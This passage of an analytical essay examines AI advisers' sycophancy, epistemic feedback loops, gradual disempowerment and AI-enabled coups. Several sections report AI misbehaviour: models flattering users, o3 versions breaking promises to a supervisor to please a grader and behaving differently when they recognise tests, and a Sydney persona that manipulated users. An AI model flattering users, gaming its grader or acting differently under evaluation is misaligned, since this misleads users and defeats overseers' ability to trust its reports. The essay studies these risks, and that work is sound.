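Companies have a similar problem with profit, which only roughly tracks what people want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests fairly well because they depend on humans. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but also by being necessary. About 60 per cent of American GDP pays for labour and about 70 per cent is consumer spending, so the economy is mostly people making things for other people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs people to staff the security services. Arkhipov could prevent a nuclear launch in 1962 because Soviet submarines needed human officers.

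If AI systems replaced most of these people, institutions would have less reason to look after them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would gain little from keeping its citizens educated, prosperous or represented. Companies that insisted on close human supervision would lose business to faster rivals. The companies that automated most would grow rich enough to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for voters to stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose control of its future this way, and perhaps die out, even if no AI system tried to seize power. They add that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would.

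Advice tools could be an early stage of this process. An official who approves every recommendation the AI system makes adds delay and expense, which a competing organisation can avoid by letting the system decide. Each organisation might make better decisions about how to reach its targets while people have less and less say over what the targets should be. The economy could boom throughout, so the usual statistics might show little sign of this.

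This is a theoretical argument, and the history of automation seems to count against it. Labour's share of the American economy has stayed stable for more than a century despite enormous technological change. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved into more complex ones, whereas AI may eventually do nearly all cognitive work better than people can. Their argument is much weaker if AI leaves people with some work that institutions depend on. It is also weaker if governments share the gains widely and voters keep enough influence to make them continue.

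### Loops that reinforce early mistakes

In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) describe three ways AI could damage society's ability to form accurate beliefs: manipulation, people's habit of handing their thinking to machines, and feedback loops between humans and AI systems. They expect the three to amplify one another. They think AI could improve people's beliefs and reasoning to an unprecedented degree, but that it won't do so by default. The thirty authors include the writer Brian Christian, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Kellin Pelrine, and Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who ran the experiments in which AI talked people out of conspiracy theories.

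Forethought's *AI for epistemics* explains why early mistakes could compound. Good information and reasoning tools make it easier for people to recognise further improvements, as happened during the Scientific Revolution, while bad ones make it harder to see what is wrong. A cult may cut its members off from friends who question it, and Scientology treats psychiatry's rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy. AI adds two more ways for mistakes to compound. Models learn from text that earlier models wrote, so inaccurate output can make future models less accurate. Early AI systems also shape what users expect, and therefore which AI products companies can sell later.

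There is already some evidence that material can pass from one AI system to others through text published online. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could make Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, behave like Sydney. The harm was small, but nobody had planned for the personality to spread.

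*Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes bixonimania, an apparently fabricated disease that first appeared in preprints credited to a nonexistent researcher. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity all repeated it as real, and so did human researchers who relied on AI output. Once a false claim appears in researchers' own papers, later readers and AI systems may mistake those papers for independent confirmation. A single case can't show how often this happens, and in this one someone did discover the problem.

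The loop could also run with few people involved. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI systems report the news and other AI systems absorb and spread their reports. This could contaminate the original sources that humans and machines use to check what is true.

Whether error in such a loop levels off depends on how quickly people remove old errors compared with how quickly AI passes them on. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) studies this with a mathematical model in which AI influences what people tell each other and then retrains on the result. In a much simpler model, each generation of AI adds one unit of new error and keeps a fraction *r* of the error it inherits. If *r* is below one, total error levels off at 1/(1 − *r*), which is 2 units when *r* is 0.5 and 10 units when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is one or more, error grows without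 limit. Better fact-checking lowers *r*, and AI could help with that.

Forethought concludes that the same loops could lead to a world in which anyone can easily check a claim and lying becomes harder than finding out the truth, or to one in which people withdraw into separate AI-filtered versions of reality. In the second world, even propagandists might lose track of the truth, because their own AI systems would learn from the same polluted information. Both extremes become more likely as AI makes labour cheap. For example, deceiving a country for a long time has historically required many willing helpers, some of whom might refuse as the lies got worse, and AI could replace those helpers.

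### Whether people can adapt in time

People and institutions adapt as technology changes. When they discover that a source is unreliable, they can stop trusting it and find other ways to check claims. They may also take a long time to adopt AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they had redesigned their buildings and working practices around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform society too, partly because organisations have good reason to be cautious where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, people will have time to notice problems and respond, although Narayanan and Kapoor stress that a normal technology can still have large and unpredictable effects.

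Forethought replies that AI will change the information people receive much faster than they can adapt. Kulveit and colleagues point out that society has needed decades of painful experience to learn about the dangers of spam, online radicalisation and social media algorithms. AI will produce subtler versions of these, and may produce new dangers before people have learned to handle the previous ones. Competition also limits how cautious an organisation can be.

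Slow adoption offers less protection from bad advice than from other uses of AI. A hospital may need years to approve a diagnostic system, but a minister can consult a chatbot today without changing how the ministry works. The same ministry may take years to adopt a reliable forecasting system, which would delay the benefits that the hopeful view depends on. Armies and manufacturers also take time to turn new designs into working weapons, so slow adoption narrows the gap only if it delays gains in power more than it delays good advice.

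Some tools favour those who want the truth, so people do not always have to adapt faster than the technology changes. If readers could easily trace a claim to its source, politicians might respond with subtler language, but Forethought expects that faking the source would remain hard. Forethought also describes a case in which institutions adapt too slowly. Employees begin to get most of their information through personal AI systems, which tend to give colleagues similar pictures of the world. Their employer ends up with a distorted view of events without having decided to adopt the technology, and regulators act too late to prevent it.

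## Whether AI advisers tell powerful people what they want to hear

Sycophancy, or unwarranted flattery and agreement, matters most when the user is powerful. Researchers have measured it in dozens of chatbots and tested its effects on thousands of ordinary people. They know much less about how it affects presidents, generals and chief executives.

### How training on approval produces sycophancy

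OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers train a chatbot using several scores, called reward signals. Some measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it.

When users are wrong and can't check an AI's answer, they can approve of an inaccurate one. Suppose a minister wrongly believes that a rival state will back down in a dispute, and one answer agrees while another explains the mistake. A rater who can check the facts will prefer the correction, but one who can't may well prefer the answer that matches their own view. In the simplest case, the rater checks properly a fraction *c* of the time and otherwise picks the agreeable answer, so training favours agreement whenever *c* is below one half. For arithmetic *c* is close to one, but for a rival state's intentions it may be close to zero. When the user is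 right, the agreeable answer is also the accurate one, so those cases can't teach the model to prefer accuracy over agreement.

*AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers concluded in 2024 that sycophancy was common among AI assistants, probably partly because people prefer sycophantic answers.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, and the new version told users what they wanted to hear. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the existing signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

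OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Automated evaluations looked good, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the company had no launch test for sycophancy. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began withdrawing the update on Monday. Users' approval had helped to cause the problem, and OpenAI then took that approval as a sign that the update was fine. OpenAI changed several things at once, though, so its account doesn't show how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

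A model may also learn to please whatever scores its answers, even when that isn't the user. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. They taught one copy that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and taught the other the reverse.

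Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. Copies of a late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if they had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent if they had learned that it rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40 and 24 per cent. As training went on, the model's behaviour depended much more on what it had learned the grader rewarded.

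Trying to please a grader is different from flattering the user. In one example, the user asked for an odd number, but the model ignored the request because other text in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. Such a model might flatter a leader if it had learned that graders reward users' approval, and be blunt if it had learned that they penalise flattery. It could also behave differently when tested. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested on whose side they take, and give the answer they infer the evaluators want. A developer might therefore see an adviser contradict its users in every test and still not know how it would behave when advising a president.

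### What a flattering endorsement is worth

Suppose a leader gives a plan a 60 per cent chance of being good and asks an adviser about it. An impartial adviser endorses 90 per cent of good plans and 20 per cent of bad ones. A sycophantic adviser also endorses 90 per cent of good plans, but endorses 60 per cent of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an endorsed plan is good is

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × *b*)

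where *b* is the share of bad plans that the adviser endorses. The answer is 87 per cent for the impartial adviser and 69 per cent for the sycophantic one. A leader who mistakes the sycophantic adviser for an impartial one will believe 87 per cent when the truth is 69.

The table follows 100 such plans. The leader carries out every plan the adviser endorses or, without an adviser, all of them.

| Adviser | Good plans carried out | Bad plans carried out | Chance that a plan carried out is good |
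|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Sycophantic | 54 | 24 | 69% |
| Impartial | 54 | 8 | 87% |

The sycophantic adviser lets through three times as many bad plans as the impartial one. It still stops 16 bad plans that this leader would otherwise have carried out, but it also stops 6 good ones.

A sycophantic adviser can be worse than none when the leader would otherwise have held back. Suppose a leader is considering an invasion and thinks it worthwhile only if it has at least a 75 per cent chance of being good. Without advice, the leader puts the chance at 60 per cent and does not invade. If an adviser that seems impartial endorses the plan, the leader raises that estimate to 87 per cent and invades, although the true chance is still below the threshold. A leader who knew how often the adviser endorsed bad plans would raise it only to 69 per cent and would not invade.

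The harm therefore depends on whether users can recognise flattery, and most participants in *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) could not. In the experiment, 24 students new to machine learning tried to fix faulty models with the help of two chatbots, one that validated their misconceptions and one that corrected them. The students performed worse with the validating chatbot, yet they rated the two equally helpful and reliable, and 71 per cent said they had noticed no difference. The experiment was small, and experts might have done better, but a president who asks about a pandemic or a new weapon is usually a novice too.

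### Evidence that flattery distorts judgment

The fullest evidence of harm comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, thousands of requests for advice and counted how often the replies explicitly affirmed what the user had done or proposed. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

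Some of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum's members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. O'Brien describes a case in which someone had left rubbish hanging from a branch in a park that had no bins. ChatGPT blamed the park and called the person "commendable" for looking for a bin. A popular human reply pointed out that the park expects visitors to take their rubbish home. The models also affirmed 47 per cent of statements about harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

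The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or took the forum's side. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either flattered them or did not.

Flattery made people feel more in the right, by 62 and 43 per cent in the imagined disputes and 25 per cent in the real ones. It also made them less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28, 21 and 10 per cent respectively. The effect did not depend on whether the reply was warm or neutral in tone, or whether participants believed a human had written it. But it was stronger for people who saw the adviser as more objective, as the example of the leader would suggest.

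Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of the paper, report that participants rated the flattering model's responses 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They suggest the flattery may have worked because the model mentioned the other person in the conflict, and that person's point of view, less often. The same omission could be dangerous in an adviser to a government, which needs to know how its rivals see a dispute.

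These results are limited because Reddit votes don't establish who was wrong, and people may not act on the intentions they report right after a conversation. The researchers also built the imagined disputes from cases where GPT-4o had sided with someone the forum judged to be in the wrong. The experiments therefore measure the effect of a chatbot affirming people who are probably mistaken, not the overall effect of asking chatbots for advice.

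### Evidence that sycophantic advice can still help

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tried to measure something closer to the overall effect. They recruited about 1,500 American adults and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how to divide an investment between a savings account and a fund, or how much tax somebody owed. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made the decision alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

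The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. About 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and in each of the 30 tasks it agreed with users and flattered them on average. But people with opposite leanings made more similar choices after talking to it than when deciding alone, by 0.22 standard deviations on average, so it did not push them further towards what they already wanted to do. This effect was statistically significant in 10 of the tasks, while in one task the chatbot significantly pushed people apart. In tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

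Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 per cent wrongly predicted that the chatbot would push choices apart. Only 10 per cent predicted that it would pull them together as strongly as it did.

Flattery affected participants, whose choices converged less with the more sycophantic chatbot than with the less sycophantic one. But even the more sycophantic chatbot did not make their choices more varied than deciding alone did, probably because the chatbots also gave useful information. Someone leaning towards keeping all the money may hear several arguments for doing so and still learn that any amount they send will probably double.

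The experiment's results are also somewhat reassuring about the market. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models. The average model was about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot, and newer models were not clearly worse.

Both improvements were modest. Only the tasks with correct answers show that judgment improved, because choices would also converge if a chatbot gave everyone the same mistaken advice. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, participants felt more confident even in tasks with no correct answer, where nobody could tell whether the added confidence was justified. The conversations lasted at most four minutes and concerned small sums or hypothetical choices that participants had just read about.

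### Why the two results differ

Much of the conflict comes from the studies' different comparison groups. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with one that did not flatter, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering AI with no AI. In the example of the 100 plans, 24 bad plans go ahead with the sycophantic adviser, compared with 8 with the impartial adviser and 40 without advice. The same chatbot could therefore produce both sets of results.

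Cheng and colleagues measured how right people felt and whether they intended to make amends, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann measured decisions, most of them for real money. People want to think well of themselves when discussing their own quarrels, but few have any pride at stake when estimating a stranger's tax bill.

The two experiments tested different amounts of flattery, which may be why their results also seem to conflict on whether users want it. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred a model about as flattering as commercial chatbots to a less flattering one. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people preferred a model roughly like those chatbots to a more flattering one. These findings are consistent if people like about as much flattery as they already get. Companies would then have little commercial reason to make their chatbots either more or less sycophantic.

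A leader's decisions can resemble either experiment. While a president is still choosing among several options, a chatbot may supply a fact that nobody had considered. Once the president has announced a policy and staked their reputation on it, admitting a mistake is more like apologising after a quarrel, and flattery will probably do more harm.

### Executives forecasting a share price

One experiment did recruit people with some authority. In *Research*, a 2025 article for the *Harvard Business Review*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders report on nearly 300 managers and executives who forecast the share price of the chip company Nvidia.

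In an experiment described in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), executives looked at a chart of Nvidia's recent price, which had risen sharply, and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the question in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone, after which everyone made a new forecast. The executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' new forecasts proved less accurate than their first ones, and the new forecasts of those who had talked to colleagues proved more accurate.

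ChatGPT also seemed to make the executives overconfident. They became more likely to give a price with decimals, as if they could predict it almost exactly, while the discussion groups became less likely to do so.

The experiment is weak evidence about AI advice in general. It covered one company's shares over one month, and the version of ChatGPT used had no live market data. ChatGPT users became more optimistic, so they might have beaten the discussion groups in a month when the price soared. A fairer test would cover dozens of companies, some with rising prices and some with falling ones.

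The experiment also provides only weak evidence about sycophancy. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT encouraged the executives to assume that past rises would continue, and that its detailed, confident answers impressed them. An adviser could do both without flattering anyone. To detect flattery, the researchers would have needed to check whether ChatGPT gave optimistic answers to optimists and pessimistic answers to pessimists. But the experiment suggests that professional experience does not protect people from bad AI advice, and that colleagues can add caution that a chatbot does not.

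### Whether AI systems defer to rank

If AI systems defer to authority, they might flatter powerful users more than other users. Experiments on this seem to conflict, mainly because some present the user as the authority and others present somebody else as one.

A user's claimed expertise appears to have little effect on how often a model agrees with them. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked seven small models multiple-choice questions and added that the user believed a particular wrong answer. The models agreed with the user 64 per cent of the time on average. When the user also claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert such as a professor, the rate differed by at most 4.4 per cent in any model. The researchers also looked inside two of the models and found that they barely distinguished between experts and beginners.

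The authority of a third party matters much more. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three small models medical questions with a wrong hint from a person of a stated rank. When the hint came from a board-certified physician, the models' accuracy fell to between 15 and 34 per cent on questions they could answer correctly without a hint. The same hint from a first-year medical student had almost no effect.

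*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) compared how eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, responded to wrong answers from a "verified source" and from a user who claimed to be an expert. When a note attributed the wrong answer to a verified source, seven of the models abandoned between 45 and 88 per cent of their correct answers. The user's claim of expertise had less effect on most of those seven. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted both.

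The researchers also found signs that deference to users and deference to sources work differently inside a model. When they removed a pattern of internal activity associated with trusting sources from three models, the models followed wrong sources roughly 65 to 80 percentage points less often, but their tendency to agree with users changed far less. A developer could therefore train a model to disagree with users when they are wrong and still leave it just as likely to follow a misleading document.

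If these results extend to political rank, a president who types a question into a chatbot may get no special deference. But the president's opinion can also reach the chatbot through other sources. An aide might write that the president has already reviewed and approved the plan, or a tool that searches government files might find the president's view in an official strategy. The chatbot would then treat the president's own belief as outside evidence and return it to the president as confirmation. None of these experiments tested this. They varied expertise or the reliability of a source, and a president has power without necessarily knowing more.

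Leaders may also get more agreement because their questions are hard. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked models the same question many times to see how much their answers varied, then suggested a different answer. The models usually switched to the suggested answer more often when their earlier answers had varied. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched 5.5 per cent of the time when it had always given the same answer, and 21.9 per cent when it had not. Many of the models also switched more often when the suggestion came from a senior economist or an attending physician. Questions about war and diplomacy rarely have answers that a model could be sure of, so models may readily adopt an answer that a leader suggests.

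A leader's manner could also affect how much an assistant flatters them. The computer scientist Daniel Khashabi told O'Brien that models become more sycophantic when users are more emphatic. OpenAI says that a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations sometimes makes sycophancy worse. A leader who states opinions forcefully to the same assistant every day may therefore get more flattery than a stranger would, even if the assistant ignores the leader's title.

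### The human yes-men that AI would replace

Leaders were flattered long before chatbots existed. Without an AI adviser, a leader would often rely on a nervous subordinate, who may be more prone to flattery than the strangers on Reddit with whom Cheng and colleagues compared their models.

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast explained why subordinates may echo their bosses' opinions even when the bosses would prefer the truth. A boss who can't see how carefully a subordinate has investigated a question may judge the work by whether its conclusion matches the boss's own impression. The subordinate then gains by guessing that impression and adjusting the report to fit it. Larger rewards encourage the subordinate to work harder, but also to adjust the report more. AI training can create a similar problem when raters judge answers they can't check.

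Flattery can harm even experienced leaders. In *Set Up for a Fall* (2011), Park, Westphal and Stern found that chief executives who received more flattery and agreement from colleagues were more confident in their own strategic judgment and less likely to change strategy when their companies performed badly. The study was observational, so other differences between the companies may explain part of the result.

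Power also changes how people use advice. *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reported that people with more power were more confident in their judgments, gave less weight to other people's advice and were less accurate. Giving advice less weight might protect leaders from a misleading chatbot, but it may not protect them from flattery, which they can accept without changing their minds. A leader who welcomes endorsements but dismisses objections would lose most of the value of honest advice and still suffer most of the harm from sycophancy.

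Whether AI helps or harms therefore depends on the advisers a leader already has. Suppose a dictator's frightened staff endorse 90 per cent of good plans and 80 per cent of bad ones. Of the 100 plans in the earlier example, they would endorse 32 bad ones, compared with 24 for the sycophantic chatbot. The dictator would do better with the chatbot, but a prime minister with candid officials would do worse with it. A chatbot has no career to protect, and a leader can privately ask it for the best case against a plan without losing face. But it can make decisions worse if the leader stops consulting the one colleague who would have objected.

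Some leaders already use chatbots. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he often consulted ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. Earlier that year, *New Scientist* obtained records of ChatGPT use by Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Kristersson's questions invite disagreement, which is a sensible way to use a sycophantic adviser. Neither case shows whether the answers changed or improved a decision.

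### The experiment that is missing

None of the experiments described here has the most important combination: people with real power, decisions they care about, and a comparison with their usual advisers. Researchers could study this combination in two stages.

The first stage would test only AI systems. Researchers would write several hundred policy plans, give half of them serious flaws that independent experts agree on, and ask various models to assess them. They would present each plan as the work of an anonymous citizen, a junior official or a head of government. They would also vary whether the author was the user or appeared in a document the model had to read. The results would replace the invented figures of 20 and 60 per cent in the worked example with measured ones.

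This experiment would be cheap to run. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need only about 23 flawed plans per condition to detect a rise from 20 to 60 per cent in the share a model endorses. They would need about 290 per condition to detect a rise from 20 to 30 per cent.

In the second stage, the researchers would recruit mayors, senior officials and executives. Each would bring a plan they were seriously considering and estimate its chance of success. The researchers would randomly assign them to get no advice, consult their usual staff, use an ordinary chatbot or use a chatbot trained to be less sycophantic. They would then record who changed their plan and, where possible, how each plan turned out. Because real plans can take years to succeed or fail, the participants would also assess a fictional plan with a hidden flaw.

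Sycophancy would be worsening the judgment of the people whose judgment matters most if leaders missed more flaws with the ordinary chatbot than with their staff, and if models endorsed more bad plans when a powerful person proposed them. If leaders caught more flaws with the chatbot, then even a sycophantic adviser would be better than their staff.

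## Whether the best advice goes to those who seek power

An AI adviser that never flatters anyone could still widen the gap between power and wisdom if people with poor judgment use it to gain power over people with better judgment.

### How better advice for everyone can make things worse

In an illustrative example, two actors hold equal power. The first scores 0.8 for judgment and the second 0.3, so power-weighted judgment, *J*, is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.55. An advice tool then raises each score by 0.05. The first actor uses it to govern better. The second also uses it to outmanoeuvre the first, and ends up with 80 per cent of the power. *J* falls to 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.35, or 0.45, even though both actors' judgment has improved.

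If a tool raises everyone's judgment by *d* and moves a share of power *m* from the better judge to the worse one, and their scores differ by *D*, then the change in *J* is

*d* − *mD*

In the example this is 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.5, or −0.10. The tool does more harm than good whenever *m* is greater than *d*/*D*, which here is a tenth of all power, so it does net harm once the second actor has more than 60 per cent. If the first actor had ended up with 80 per cent instead, the same tool would have done a great deal of good, raising *J* to 0.75.

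How far power moves depends on how much better one side's advice is than the other's. Under a very simple rule, each side's share of power equals its share of the total strategic skill. If a tool doubles both sides' skill, they still hold half each, and *J* rises to 0.60. The second actor would have to become more than one and a half times as effective as the first to get past 60 per cent, and four times as effective to reach 80 per cent. Real politics is less smooth, since a general who narrowly wins a coup may take everything. But the rule explains why most of the worry is about unequal access to the tools, and much less about the tools themselves.

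The example also assumes that the person seeking power is the worse judge, which isn't always true. People sometimes seek power because those in charge are ignoring a real danger. But someone who seizes power illegitimately has good reason to remove people who might object, and removing them leaves fewer people to point out mistakes. If the second actor's score falls from 0.35 to 0.25 after sacking the critics, *J* drops further, to 0.37.

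### Exclusive access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at the skills people need to seize power, such as political strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. The danger arises when only a few people have access to these systems. If everyone had access, a small group would still struggle to take over a country, because others could use their own systems to resist.

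Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the people most likely to get the best AI advice are the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and senior military officials. The number of organisations at the frontier may shrink as costs rise, or because a government merges them into one project for security. The first organisation to automate AI research might also get far ahead of the rest. Access could narrow inside each organisation too. Companies will probably restrict dangerous abilities even among their own staff, but a chief executive could demand an exemption for productivity, or a head of state for national security. Many researchers now need the strongest models for their work, but if AI takes over that work, they will lose their access along with their jobs.

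Outsiders might not realise how large the advantage had become. When *AI-Enabled Coups* appeared in April 2025, no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do.

Much of the danger that Forethought describes comes from autonomous weapons, but strategic advice could help someone seize power without them. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and elected leaders have also removed the limits on their own power step by step, which is known as backsliding. A leader with exclusive access to excellent advice could ask which legal loopholes to exploit, which allies to win over, and in what order to weaken the courts, the press and the electoral commission so that each step looked defensible. Advice on timing and messaging also matters, because coups often succeed when everyone expects them to. A head of state might also ask how to get the army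 to adopt AI systems that obey the head of state personally, and later whether those systems were loyal enough to support a coup.

One human strategist could give some of this advice. AI differs partly in scale, because a leader could run a huge number of AI strategists at once, each working much faster than a person. They could draft thousands of messages tailored to different voters, or search all of a country's laws for unused powers. Governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce minor laws strictly against opponents and ignore the same offences by supporters.

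The AI strategists would also replace people who might refuse to help the leader. Advice alone makes strategists, lawyers, pollsters, speechwriters and intelligence analysts less necessary. Replacing civil servants, election officials and soldiers requires AI systems that act as well as advise, and replacing soldiers also requires robots. After a successful coup, the new ruler could even do without the allies who helped. Strikes would lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

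A plot with fewer helpers also has fewer potential informers. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot with 20 people stays secret with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If AI advisers and assistants replace all but three of them, the probability rises to about 86 per cent. AI systems could also expose a plot, and Forethought recommends that developers design them to alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. But somebody with exclusive access might be able to remove that feature.

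This case rests on reasoning and hypothetical scenarios, since nobody has yet carried out such a coup. It also concerns AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. Forethought thinks many would-be usurpers would act only if they had an easy chance. If so, access to such AI could prompt some attempts as well as help them succeed, and modest obstacles could prevent many.

Forethought warns in *AI for AI for Epistemics* that an early advantage may also last, because people who turn better information into money or political power could use these to stay ahead. Wealthy people may get the best tools even without an early advantage, because once AI does most of the development work, anyone who can afford enough computing power can build strong tools quickly. An investor with slightly better forecasts could spend the profits on computing power, use it to improve the forecasts, and repeat the cycle.

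Forethought offers no evidence that this is happening. The leader's advantage grows only if it gains from being ahead faster than rivals catch up by copying its tools, and rivals can copy AI quite quickly. One method is distillation, in which developers train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Rivals can't do this if the stronger model is available only inside the company that built it.

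### How unequal access is now

The largest gap is probably between AI companies and everyone else. Mills (2026), who spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies, reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The internal models do not yet match the AI described in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which far surpasses human intellect in virtually every field.

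The companies are holding these models back because they have struggled to make them safe, and employees are debating whether future ones should ever be released. Mills reports that some people see keeping them internal as a solution, with outsiders getting access only through particular products, for example in science or mathematics. This might well prevent accidents and misuse by the public, but it would also make the companies' temporary advantage permanent. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself.

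Companies also release some models to selected users first. When Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked it first for general ability (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), but only cybersecurity defenders chosen by Google could use it (Franzen, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, 2026). Everyone else got access on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). The previous model, Gemini 4 Argon, went to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Both delays lasted 13 days, which is long enough to fix some software but probably too short for anyone to gain much political power from better advice.

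Governments have started to influence who gets access to advanced AI models. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) describes how Anthropic extended access to Mythos, then its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen countries. Less than two weeks later, in June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of Mythos and of Fable, a more limited public version. The government also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public, but later lifted both restrictions. In July, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the White House was deciding which organisations could use the companies' restricted models (cited in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House called participation voluntary.

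This shows how quickly a government can take an adviser away from other governments. It doesn't show that American officials kept the best advice for themselves, and there are ordinary security reasons to restrict a model that is good at hacking. Winter-Levy expects tighter restrictions, and a world divided between countries with and without access, if AI progress speeds up and the best systems become hard to copy.

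Two people with the same model may get very different help from it if one can afford to run it far more. If a single attempt at a difficult plan has a 1 per cent chance of producing a good one, a hundred attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one, though the user still has to recognise it. Computing power is very unevenly spread between countries. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. These figures describe where the chips are, but people elsewhere can rent them. To measure how unequal advice is, we would need to know how much computing power individual leaders, parties and companies use for it.

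Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how far ahead the best publicly available closed models can get. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lead by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

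The research group Epoch AI has made a similar comparison using its own index of general ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have made estimates for cybersecurity.

| What the tests measured | How far the best open-weight model lagged | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
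| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Cybersecurity, for a model from June 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |

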